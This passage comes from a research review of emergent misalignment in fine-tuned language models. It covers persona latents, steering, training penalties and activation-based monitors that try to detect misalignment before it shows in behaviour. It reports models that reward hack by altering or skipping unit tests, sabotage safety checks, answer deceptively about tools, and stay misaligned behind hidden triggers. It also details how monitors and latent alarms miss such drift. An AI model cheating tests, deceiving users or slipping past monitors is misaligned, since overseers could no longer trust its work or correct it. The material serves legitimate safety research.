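The proposed explanation is that a model learns during pre-training to imitate many characters, including malicious and sarcastic ones. If the fine-tuning replies recommend driving on bald tires, the model could learn only that piece of bad advice, but activating a character who gives bad advice in general would also lower its loss. That character has other habits too, so the model becomes malicious on subjects that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

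If the toxic persona makes bad advice more probable, then adding latent #10 to the original model, without fine-tuning it, should lower the loss on bad-advice data. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the loss on every incorrect-advice dataset and raised it on almost all the correct-advice ones. They then used the change in loss to predict whether data was correct or incorrect. The area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000. Fine-tuning on bad advice could therefore lower the loss by strengthening the latent, although the experiment doesn't show that this is the main way it does so.

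Another kind of evidence came from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding inaccurate answers without giving it bad answers to copy. The resulting models mentioned alternative characters in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona, much more often than models rewarded for accurate answers did.

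In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed the supposed persona from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during training to see whether misalignment would still develop. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the differences in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. From these differences, Nadaf extracted four directions in each of four subject areas. The four sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical and random sets would overlap by about 0.0008. The model therefore had a representation of reckless speakers that was shared across subject areas before any bad fine-tuning.

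Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the directions can control misalignment, but it's less clear that they explain why the effects of narrow training spread. Removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on, so it had nothing to generalize from. Nadaf also took the directions from a chat model, so they might have formed after pre-training.

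### Latents that fall

A search for latents that increase misses any that fine-tuning suppresses. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) applies the same search to the 1,000 latents that decreased most. Several were active on advice, explanations and answers to questions. Adding some of them back to misaligned models made the models behave better.

The latent with the largest decrease, #-1, also had the strongest effect. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. It was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply in chat data, and on instructional prose that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone in web text. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

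Subtracting the assistant latents from the original model often produced little misalignment, whereas the toxic and sarcastic latents could be used both to cause misalignment and to reduce it. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic and sarcastic latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protection against it. On this account, training on bad advice weakens the model's usual character as well as strengthening a bad one.

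A fall in the assistant latent would be an ambiguous warning sign. When the researchers subtracted this latent, GPT-5 described the resulting answers as creative, abstract and whimsical, so fine-tuning a model to write poetry could plausibly lower it without doing harm. A fall in this latent together with a rise in latent #10 would be more worrying than either alone, but OpenAI did not test the combination as a warning sign.

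### Do other models have similar latents?

GPT-4o is closed, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) tried a similar search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. They measured activations only at the last token before the answer and looked for the latents most closely aligned with the average change.

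Researchers found latents for evil role-play, psychological manipulation and fictional villains. In each model, they picked ten that seemed relevant and set them to zero at a single layer. The rate of misaligned answers fell significantly but not to zero, so the ten latents were only part of the cause.

Their Llama results also show a risk of false alarms. The ten latents increased more after bad medical advice than after good, but they also increased after the good advice, by more than the researchers expected.

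In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. For each resulting model, they trained a control on harmless answers about the same subject, then ranked latents by how much they differed between the two. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 16.7% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for the controls.

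Even with this control, most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment. Many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation. The rest followed the pattern in GPT-4o, with increases in latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation. Latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity decreased.

The researchers selected 126 candidate latents by their descriptions and steered the harmless models with each. Only 25 produced misalignment. The strongest, a Gemma 3 latent for harmful jailbreak characters, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning that model. Qwen's strongest latent reached 16%, less than any of its harmful fine-tunes. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with latents picked at random from the 200 that shifted most, and these almost never caused coherent misalignment.

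Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a latent had shifted and how much misalignment it could cause. A latent's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to remove it. In Llama, restoring a suppressed latent for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%, but the strongest misalignment-producing latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behavior across all three subjects.

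Three of the four effective latents in Llama, and one of the five in Qwen, also appear in Arditi and Chen's work. Both teams used the same SAEs and so searched the same set of latents, which weakens this confirmation. The Gemma results are more independent because they come from different models and from SAEs that another group trained.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 misalignment latents, to see what kind of text the latents might have come from. Many of these documents described villains, domination or abuse, although the sarcasm latents matched documents on all sorts of subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents for each latent, 21 of the 23 latents increased. But the human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent rather than coherently misaligned, and models trained on the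 raw documents often wrote answers that looked like web pages.

The result was different when the model was trained on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the documents as inspiration. Up to 10.8% of its answers were then misaligned, with little incoherence. One interpretation is that the model already learned the villain in pre-training, and that the question-and-answer pairs connect it to the assistant's role. In that case, an increase in a villain latent matters only if the villain appears in the assistant's own answers. The experiment can't settle this, because the new pairs differed from the web documents in format and were also written by a language model.

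### A shared direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem without an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe the method as computing a difference-of-means direction from one misaligned model's aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. The method also gave separate directions for particular kinds of misbehavior.

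A single shared direction is compatible with ten separate latents. The direction can be a mixture of toxicity, sarcasm and a weakened assistant persona, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits into different latents.

Nadaf found similar agreement among three misaligned Qwen models that other researchers had trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Their misalignment directions had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the baseline. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In three fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model, three of the five most important heads were in the same positions in all three, and their activations were partly interchangeable.

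This convergence is encouraging for monitoring because a direction found in one misaligned model might help detect the next. But both Qwen studies compared models fine-tuned from the same original model. These models started with the same representations, so similar bad data was likely to change them in similar ways.

### What happens when training blocks the latents

If a small set of latents causes emergent misalignment, keeping those latents from changing during fine-tuning should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this in *BLOCK-EM*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the original model with a version trained on wrong financial advice and chose 20 latents at layer 20 of 32, including some whose activation had decreased. Each latent had to cause misalignment in the original model when steered one way and reduce it in the misaligned model when steered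 the other way.

They then fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty on changes to these latents:

total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × penalty

penalty = average over tokens of [Σ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)²]

z is a latent's strength in the model during training, and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The first sum covers latents that increase with misalignment, and the second covers those that decrease. For example, if a latent in the first group goes from 0.2 to 0.5, it adds 0.09 to the penalty for that token. If it drops to 0.1 instead, it adds nothing. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

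On 29 questions that the researchers did not use to choose the latents, ordinary fine-tuning produced 40% misaligned answers. The penalty reduced this to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Freezing the layers above layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad data. Across six domains, an intermediate penalty reduced it by an average of 93%, while success at the narrow training task, such as giving bad legal advice, fell by only about 4%. This answers the main doubt about Nadaf's result, because these models learned the narrow task with much less broad misalignment.

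Penalizing 20 random latents did not help, and penalizing the 20 with the largest shifts helped only partly. The penalty was also less effective when it covered only the latents that rise or only those that fall, which fits OpenAI's finding that both kinds contribute.

All these results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training with the penalty still in place, misalignment gradually returned. After two passes with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model became misaligned without much change in the 20 latents on the training text.

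The researchers then tried to find out how misalignment had returned. It also returned when they froze all the layers above layer 20, so those layers did not have to change. When they replaced the activations at layer 20 with the original model's as the model wrote each answer, misalignment disappeared. The cause was therefore already present at that layer, outside the chosen latents. A new search found 20 other latents there that could also steer behavior, with an average effect about 60% as large as the first set's. Penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower for longer but did not eliminate it.

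An alarm that watched only the original 20 latents on the training text would not have gone off, even as nearly a third of the model's answers became misaligned. Two details limit how far this applies to ordinary monitoring. The penalty measured the latents on the financial training replies, so they might still have been active on the general questions. Training was also pushing the model away from those latents, which doesn't happen when developers only watch them. The result is most worrying for developers who want to use the same latents as both a training penalty and an alarm.

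A known latent can stay mostly inactive when a model becomes misaligned. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, some versions became both incoherent and misaligned within 5 to 10 steps. Latent #10 was not very active in these versions, so an alarm based on it would have missed the change. The researchers think this misalignment is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment, and misalignment stayed below 1% in versions that remained coherent.

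### What a ranking by activation can miss

All of these failures except the return of misalignment under a penalty involve latents that researchers had already identified. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, argue that the search for latents can miss the most important ones. Steering with each of two million latents would take too much compute, so researchers try only those whose activation changed most. They never test a latent whose activation changed little, even if it strongly affects the answer. This seems to be a real risk, since six of the ten latents in GPT-4o ranked outside the top 200 by activation.

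Their alternative, attribution, estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. For latent i at one token of the prompt, the estimate is

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and dᵢ is the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how a small change in the activations would affect the loss on the answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable. The first factor therefore measures how much the latent could increase the probability of the answer, and the second measures how far the latent is above its usual level, so a latent scores highly only when both factors are high.

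Suppose, with invented numbers, that latent A is 3.0 above its average but barely affects the answer, with g · d = −0.01. Its attribution is 0.03. Latent B is only 0.5 above its average, but g · d = −0.4, so its attribution is 0.2. B therefore ranks above A by attribution, even though A would rank first by activation. The calculation takes little compute because it uses the same gradient for every latent in the dictionary, but it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the latent changes, which isn't always true.

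Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model trained on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. For every latent, they subtracted its attribution for the aligned answer from its attribution for the misaligned one, then averaged over the pairs. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. They expect ranking by activation difference to do even worse after broader training, where many latents change for unrelated reasons.

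The top latent by attribution, named the "provocative" latent, was most active on angry political argument. Adding it to an aligned model raised the misalignment score by 53 percentage points, more than any other latent on either list. It also ranked first in a separate study of a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, so a rise in this latent could indicate either problem.

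Attribution requires only one model, so a developer could use it without an earlier version for comparison. But it also requires examples of the bad behavior. The researchers could calculate it only because the model had already given 35 misaligned answers.

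## Did these features move while behavioral tests still showed nothing?

Wang and colleagues began their search for the toxic persona latent with models that were already misaligned. They also measured the latent in models that scored 0% for misalignment on their main behavioral test, and in some of these it was clearly raised. They see this as a possible early warning, but their results don't include a model whose latent rose first and whose behavior got worse later.

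### A small share of bad data

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much of a dataset a developer has to check to avoid emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. One series mixed secure and insecure code, and the other mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice. Each model answered the 44 questions of the main test.

In the health series, misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500 of 6,000) were bad. In the code series, the misalignment score was still 0% at that share, and even 75% insecure code caused only mild misalignment. Latent #10 had already risen substantially in both series at 5% (300 bad examples), and it rose further as the share increased.

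"Before" here means at a lower dose, since each mixture produced a separate model. The feature changes in the 5% model and the misalignment at higher doses probably have a common cause, but nobody knows whether the 5% model would have become misaligned with more training on the same data.

The gap also depends on how the researchers measured each quantity. A latent's average activation can rise by any amount, but the misalignment score counts only answers that the grader rates 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If 5% bad data raised the average grade from 1.1 to 1.4 (invented numbers) without any answer reaching 4, the score would stay at 0% even though the answers had changed along with the latent. Comparing the latent with the average grade would be fairer.

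Scores on a narrower behavioral test also changed early. When Wang and colleagues ran a broader set of tests on models trained on the code mixtures, the rate of vulnerabilities in the models' own code was the first score to exceed that of a model trained only on secure code. Broad misalignment appeared slightly later. A developer who tested the skill being trained might therefore have had some warning without looking inside the model.

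An alarm would also need a threshold, and the 5% models make it hard to choose one. The main test classifies these models as aligned, so a threshold sensitive enough to flag them early would make latent #10 disagree with the test, which it matched perfectly in the main experiments.

The result is more convincing as a way to check data. Anyone who reads 60 random examples from the 5% mixture has a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one, but may not recognize subtly wrong health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that latent #10 could flag suspicious datasets. The satire latents were less useful for this because, although they changed smoothly with the share of bad data, they didn't all increase.

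### Models that learned to cheat at coding

A model reward hacks when it exploits a flaw in how training scores answers to earn the reward without doing the task. Wang and colleagues studied this in two models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that cheated on unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, by altering the tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The other model, from the o3-mini family, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader didn't detect altered tests. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time. Each model had a counterpart whose training did not reward or demonstrate cheating.

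All of these models scored 0% on the main test. Yet latent #10 was more active in the cheating version of GPT-4o than in its counterpart, though less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

The researchers suspected subtler problems and ran three more tests. In the first, they asked questions that required a tool the model didn't have and checked whether it confidently answered anyway, a behavior they call tool deception. In the second, they gave the model a chance to remove safety checks while it pursued a conflicting goal, such as making its own software more efficient. In the third, they asked about events after the model's training data ended. The cheating GPT-4o did substantially worse than its counterpart on all three, and the cheating o3-mini did worse on the first two.

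So the raised latent accompanied bad behavior that the model already had but that the 44 questions didn't bring out. It came before the behavior only in the sense that a developer could have seen it before running the extra tests. It is still useful, because the researchers had selected the latent for one kind of misalignment and it also rose with another. A developer who saw it raised next to a score of 0% would have had a reason to keep testing.

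However, the latent was a poor guide to what those tests should look for. Steering GPT-4o with latent #10 increased sabotage of oversight and invented facts, but not tool deception. To find latents that did increase tool deception, Wang and colleagues repeated their search on the prompts from the three new tests and steered with the 100 latents that had risen most. One of these, a "deception" latent that was highly active on conversations in which one character lies to another, had the second-largest effect on tool deception. A latent for descriptions of crimes had the largest effect on sabotage. Steering with either latent raised the scores on all three tests.

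The researchers found the deception latent using tests that had already exposed the deception, and they didn't check whether the latent rises before deceptive answers appear. The o3-mini run would have suited such a check, since they tracked tool deception and sabotage during training and saw both increase. But they trained their SAE on GPT-4o and reported latent #10 only for the fine-tuned GPT-4o.

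### Could the 5% models already have a hidden disposition?

The models trained on 5% bad data might also misbehave on prompts that the main test doesn't include. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, where a model behaves well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembles its training data. Their fish-recipe and Python-string experiments are examples.

The Python-string experiment shows that a model can do well on standard questions and still be misaligned. Even when 90% of its training data was insecure code, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the Python-string instruction it gave them 25.0% of the time. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with higher rates. The researchers also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of bad security advice and harmless conversations. That model passed the standard test but gave misaligned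 answers when the questions ended with a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

The behavior can stay hidden even when the training data includes no benign examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen 2.5 14B learned harmful medical behavior tied to a trigger. At most 0.5% of its answers were misaligned without the trigger, compared with 18.5% to 22.8% with it, and the proportion of benign data made little difference. The model trained on no benign data had a rate of 0.0% without the trigger and 22.8% with it.

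These results make a hidden disposition in the 5% models plausible, but the training data differed. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, a cue always separated the bad examples from the good ones. All the code was insecure and all the ordinary conversation was harmless, so the model could fit the data by behaving badly only around code. In Wang and colleagues' code series, secure and insecure answers were given to the same kinds of requests, and nothing in a request indicated which to expect. A model trained on the 5% mixture would probably learn to write insecure code only occasionally. If coding prompts made it misaligned more broadly, the effect would probably be weaker than in the Python-string experiment.

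Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Dubiński and colleagues graded outputs but did not measure internal features, and the main test Wang and colleagues used wasn't designed to resemble the training data. An experimenter could put the 44 questions into a coding template, give them to the 5% model, and compare its answers with those of a model trained only on secure code. If only the 5% model gave misaligned answers, the latent would have risen alongside an existing disposition. If neither model did, the latent might be an early sign, or it might have risen without consequence.

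Measuring latent #10 in the conditionally misaligned models while they answer standard questions would be just as informative. A monitor would have to work on such questions, because developers usually don't know which cue to try, and some cues are very hard to guess. For example, Dubiński and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add a training instruction that makes the bad behavior look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. Afterwards, an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking" elicited misaligned answers. The same instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

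### Models repaired with good data

A latent can also stay raised after bad behavior has largely disappeared from test results. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on good data. OpenAI reports that 30 steps on secure code, or 120 examples, reduced its misalignment score to 0%, while 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

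After the health training, latent #10 fell but stayed above its original level. This model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that training in a different domain mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while training in the original domain does more to reverse what the model learned. The remaining activation could be left over from the old training, although one comparison can't establish that. In this case, the broad misalignment appeared first, and the latent stayed elevated after it had stopped.

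Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment still showed in a model's behavior after a longer repair. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added the Python-string instruction, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it, and two of the eight questions accounted for most of the misaligned answers. That is far below the rates they found after mixing good and bad data, so by this measure the repair worked well but not completely.

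Repair can leave much more misalignment behind when the new training covers only one kind of task. Dubiński and colleagues cite experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to reward hack. After safety training on chat prompts, the models no longer showed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. A raised latent in a repaired model would be a good reason to test the model on tasks unlike those used for the repair.

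### Misaligned answers without the latent

The opposite also happened, with models testing badly while latent #10 changed little. These were the GPT-4o models fine-tuned on human-written data, which became misaligned and incoherent together. The datasets included vulnerable functions from public code, wrong math solutions, and, for comparison, harmless code and answers. The bad datasets led to only slightly more misalignment than the harmless ones, and not consistently.

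One model trained on harmless Python functions gave 2% misaligned and 8% incoherent answers. Asked how to keep a neighbor off the lawn, it suggested a polite request, then a "no trespassing" sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. Wang and colleagues think the training makes the model produce garbled and provocative text, some of which happens to be malicious and coherent enough to count as misaligned. Training GPT-4o on answers in a style unlike its own may be part of the reason. When the researchers had GPT-4o minimally edit the answers in four datasets, models trained on the edited versions were less incoherent and less misaligned.

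If this explanation is right, the latent's activation was correctly low because there was no toxic persona to detect, and the misalignment score failed to distinguish between two different problems.

Other harmless data can produce similar scores. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes models fine-tuned on aesthetic and scatological preferences. Only 918 and 1,039 of the 1,200 answers from each model were coherent, and 5.9% and 4.5% of those coherent answers were misaligned. Garbled output may therefore be involved here as well. The paper does not settle on a cause, but it includes weakened safety training, lost capabilities and personas among the possible causes.

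A "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, had a misalignment score of 7% even before the experiment. About half of its bad answers recommended suicide to users who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. Fine-tuning on harmless human data raised the score to as much as three times its starting level. The answers stayed coherent, so incoherence doesn't explain the increase. The training amplified an existing fault, since the bad answers were mostly of the same kinds as before. Wang and colleagues report that latent #10 is not very active after fine-tuning on human data, so it would probably have given little warning of this change.

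These cases matter to developers because most of the evidence about the latent comes from synthetic data. According to Vetter and colleagues, a language model wrote every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment.

### Searching without the misalignment questions

A search for latents could reveal an unforeseen problem only if it worked without questions that bring the problem out. Wang and colleagues took a step towards this by ranking latents using training examples instead, and the four strongest latents still ranked near the top.

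The researchers ran this search only on models trained entirely on bad data. A sample of 100 examples from a mixture with 5% bad data would contain about five bad ones, so latents connected with bad advice would probably rank lower. The choice of text also mattered when they classified models by their latents, because the misalignment questions separated good models from bad ones better than unrelated prompts did.

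The steering step still relied on the misalignment questions, and the researchers say they don't know how well it would work without them. An auditor who noticed the toxic persona among the top latents would have to work out what kind of behavior to test for.

Wang and colleagues knew which behavior to look for, and they list other advantages they had over a real audit. A language model could recognize the misbehavior in a modest number of answers. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so an SAE trained on the original model still fit the new one, and the relevant latents were likely to be among those that changed most. Ordinary post-training is longer and covers many subjects, which could make a change of the same size harder to find or require a different tool, such as a crosscoder. They leave open for future research whether the method can identify misalignment before it appears in behavior.

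## Does the internal signal come earlier in training than the behavior?

To find out whether the internal signal appears at an earlier training step than the behavior, researchers have to measure a model's activations and answers at the same checkpoints of a single training run. The monitoring experiment by Nghiem and colleagues is the most direct test found so far. Its alarm for internal changes was accurate, but it usually went off at the same checkpoint where the behavioral test crossed its threshold.

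### How the monitor works

The monitor uses directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction by humans), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, and combined each prompt with 30 questions, which gave 150 activations per side. They computed the directions from the original model and kept them fixed.

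Fine-tuning paused every 10 steps so that 115 neutral prompts could be run through the model. The prompts covered technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and a few pressed the model to agree with the user. Drift along a trait direction is the change in the projection onto that direction since the start of training. It is divided by the length of the original model's average activation so that different models can be compared. Each checkpoint has seven drift values, one for each trait.

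For each model, the researchers trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that uses the seven drifts to estimate the share of the model's answers that are misaligned. The training data came from 48 fine-tuning runs on insecure code, a mixture with some compliant answers to harmful requests, bad medical advice, and school mathematics. An alarm goes off when the estimate exceeds 6%.

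GPT-4o graded one answer to each of the behavioral test's 72 questions. When all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint meets the 6% threshold for being dangerous if at least five are misaligned.

### How accurate was the alarm?

The researchers tested the monitor on 36 new runs, using three datasets they had not used to build it: risky financial advice, subtle professional misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on each dataset with three random seeds. Every run used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

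The runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of the dangerous ones, a false negative rate of 1.8%, and raised an alarm at five of the 251 safe ones, a false positive rate of 2.0%. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.989, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint a higher estimate than a randomly chosen safe one.

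The same test on simpler signals gave worse results:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Main axis of the seven-trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Size of the total drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
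| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The "evil" persona vector comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025), which proposed using directions for character traits to monitor and predict the effects of fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the vector from the published prompts, contrasting evil answers with helpful ones. A shift along this single direction was a sensitive sign of misalignment, but it also occurred at a quarter of the safe checkpoints. Other ways of converting the shift into an estimate cut the false alarms to 8.4% but missed about 15% of the dangerous checkpoints. These figures compare the shift with behavior at the same checkpoint, so they don't show how well it predicts a trait that appears later.

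The SAE result is weak evidence about the large dictionaries that OpenAI used, because Nghiem and colleagues trained an SAE with only 256 latents on a small sample of activations, which took a few seconds per model. With a different regression method, the same latents ranked the checkpoints well (AUROC 0.975) but still missed 42% of the dangerous ones, mainly because of where the threshold fell.

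Training loss was a poor predictor, even though it often tracks misalignment within a run. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment mostly rises as training loss falls, for example when Qwen2.5-32B is trained on risky financial advice. But the loss also falls when a model learns something harmless, and the same loss value can mean different things for different datasets. That would explain why a rule learned on four datasets failed on the next three.

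When the researchers replaced the seven traits with seven unrelated properties, such as formality, humor and warmth, the monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. With random directions, it missed 43.9%. The choice of traits therefore matters, but some traits were much more useful than others. With the honesty direction alone, the monitor missed only 2.8%. With harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness together, it missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (29%), including every one in Llama. A developer can use the seven numbers as a joint signal but can't read them as separate measurements of honesty or ambition.

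Two choices probably make the main result look better than it would be in ordinary use. The first is the use of a random forest. Gradient boosting, a related method, ranked checkpoints better on the original four datasets, but on the new data it raised false alarms at 11.6% of the safe checkpoints. Ridge regression, a simpler linear method, raised false alarms at 21.1% of the safe checkpoints and missed 16.6% of the dangerous ones.

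The second is the choice of new datasets. Two of the three contain bad advice, and so does one of the original four. When the researchers trained the monitor without the original bad medical advice dataset and then tested it on that dataset, it missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. In another test, they left out every advice dataset. The monitor missed only 7.6% when its training data included reckless stories about extreme sports, but 68.0% when those were removed too, which left few or no dangerous examples to train on for most of the models. The monitor can apparently recognize a new kind of bad data, but only after training on some other kind that made the model misaligned.

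The third dataset, the number sequences, made none of the models misaligned. It supplied all 12 of the safe runs, so telling safe runs from dangerous ones was the same as telling number sequences from advice. The extreme-sports control was a harder test, because its harmful and harmless runs differed only in the replies. The monitor's estimate for the harmless Llama runs was about a fifth as high as for the harmful ones, although both drifted substantially. The monitor missed six dangerous checkpoints in this control, all with measured rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold. Four of the six were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints in total.

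### When did the alarm go off?

The model became dangerous in 24 of the 36 new runs. The alarm came before this happened in four of those runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. The mean lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Since readings were 10 steps apart, a mean of 0.4 steps amounts to a net lead of about one checkpoint across all 24 runs combined.

Nghiem and colleagues also summarize this result as an alarm "at or before" the crossing in 20 of 24 runs. That is correct, but 16 of the 20 are ties, so the monitor gave advance warning in only 4 runs. An alarm that copied the behavioral test would go off at or before the crossing in all 24 runs and never give any advance warning.

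Even the four early alarms may not reflect an earlier internal change. They came from all three Llama runs and one of the Qwen runs on risky financial advice, while three of the four late alarms came from Gemma on subtle misinformation. The monitor would produce this pattern if it slightly overestimated the current rate for one combination of model and data and slightly underestimated it for another. An overestimate will cross 6% early even if it contains no information about the future.

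The measured crossing is also imprecise. If a model's true rate of misaligned answers is 10% and the 72 answers are independent, there is about a 14% chance that four or fewer will be misaligned and the checkpoint will be classed as safe. The crossing would then probably appear to happen at the next checkpoint. A difference of one checkpoint in either direction could therefore be due to chance.

The internal signal could not have come much earlier than the behavior in these runs, because the models became misaligned soon after training began. In the 24 dangerous runs, on average only about four of the 13 checkpoints were below the threshold, so even a perfect forecast could have come only a few dozen steps early. Readings every 10 steps would also miss a lead of less than 10 steps.

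A more basic limitation is that Nghiem and colleagues trained the random forest to estimate the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. The more accurate its estimates are, the more closely the alarm will coincide with the behavior. To test whether the activations contain information about future behavior that the behavioral scores so far do not, researchers would have to train a model on the activations to predict the rate 20 or 50 steps later, and compare it with one given only those scores.

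### How many of the alarms would be true?

Error rates of about 2% sound low, but their meaning depends on how often fine-tuning goes wrong. Half of the checkpoints in the experiment were dangerous. Suppose that a company fine-tunes 10,000 models, that one in 100 becomes dangerous, and that the error rates from the experiment apply to whole runs:

| | Dangerous runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 98 | 198 |
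| No alarm | 2 | 9,702 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Of the 296 alarms, 98 are true, or about one in three, so an alarm alone would be a poor reason to discard a model. The monitor would still be useful as a screen, because the company could run the full behavioral test on only the 296 flagged models and find 98 of the 100 dangerous ones.

The error rates may not apply to whole runs, because Nghiem and colleagues measured them for checkpoints. A safe run has 13 chances to produce a false alarm. If each had a 2% probability of producing one, independent of the others, 23% of the safe runs would produce at least one, and only about one alarm in 24 would be true. In the experiment, though, all five false positives came shortly before a run became dangerous, and none of the 12 safe runs produced an alarm.

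Twelve runs are too few to estimate the monitor's false-alarm rate precisely. Even if the true rate were 22% per run, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 12 runs. The monitor's alarms could therefore be nearly always right or, if dangerous runs are rare, nearly always wrong. A company could get a better estimate by running the monitor on several hundred ordinary fine-tunes.

### Does the monitor work on other models and training methods?

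The monitor did worse when Nghiem and colleagues switched to full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights, without adjusting the monitor. It raised no false alarms but missed 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints. The AUROC was still 0.931, so the monitor mostly ranked the checkpoints correctly, but its estimates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers could choose that threshold only because they already knew which checkpoints were dangerous.

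The drift along the main axis also developed much faster with full fine-tuning, reaching its plateau by step 10, than with LoRA, where it built up over about 60 steps. A developer who took the first reading at step 10 of full fine-tuning would miss the start of the internal change.

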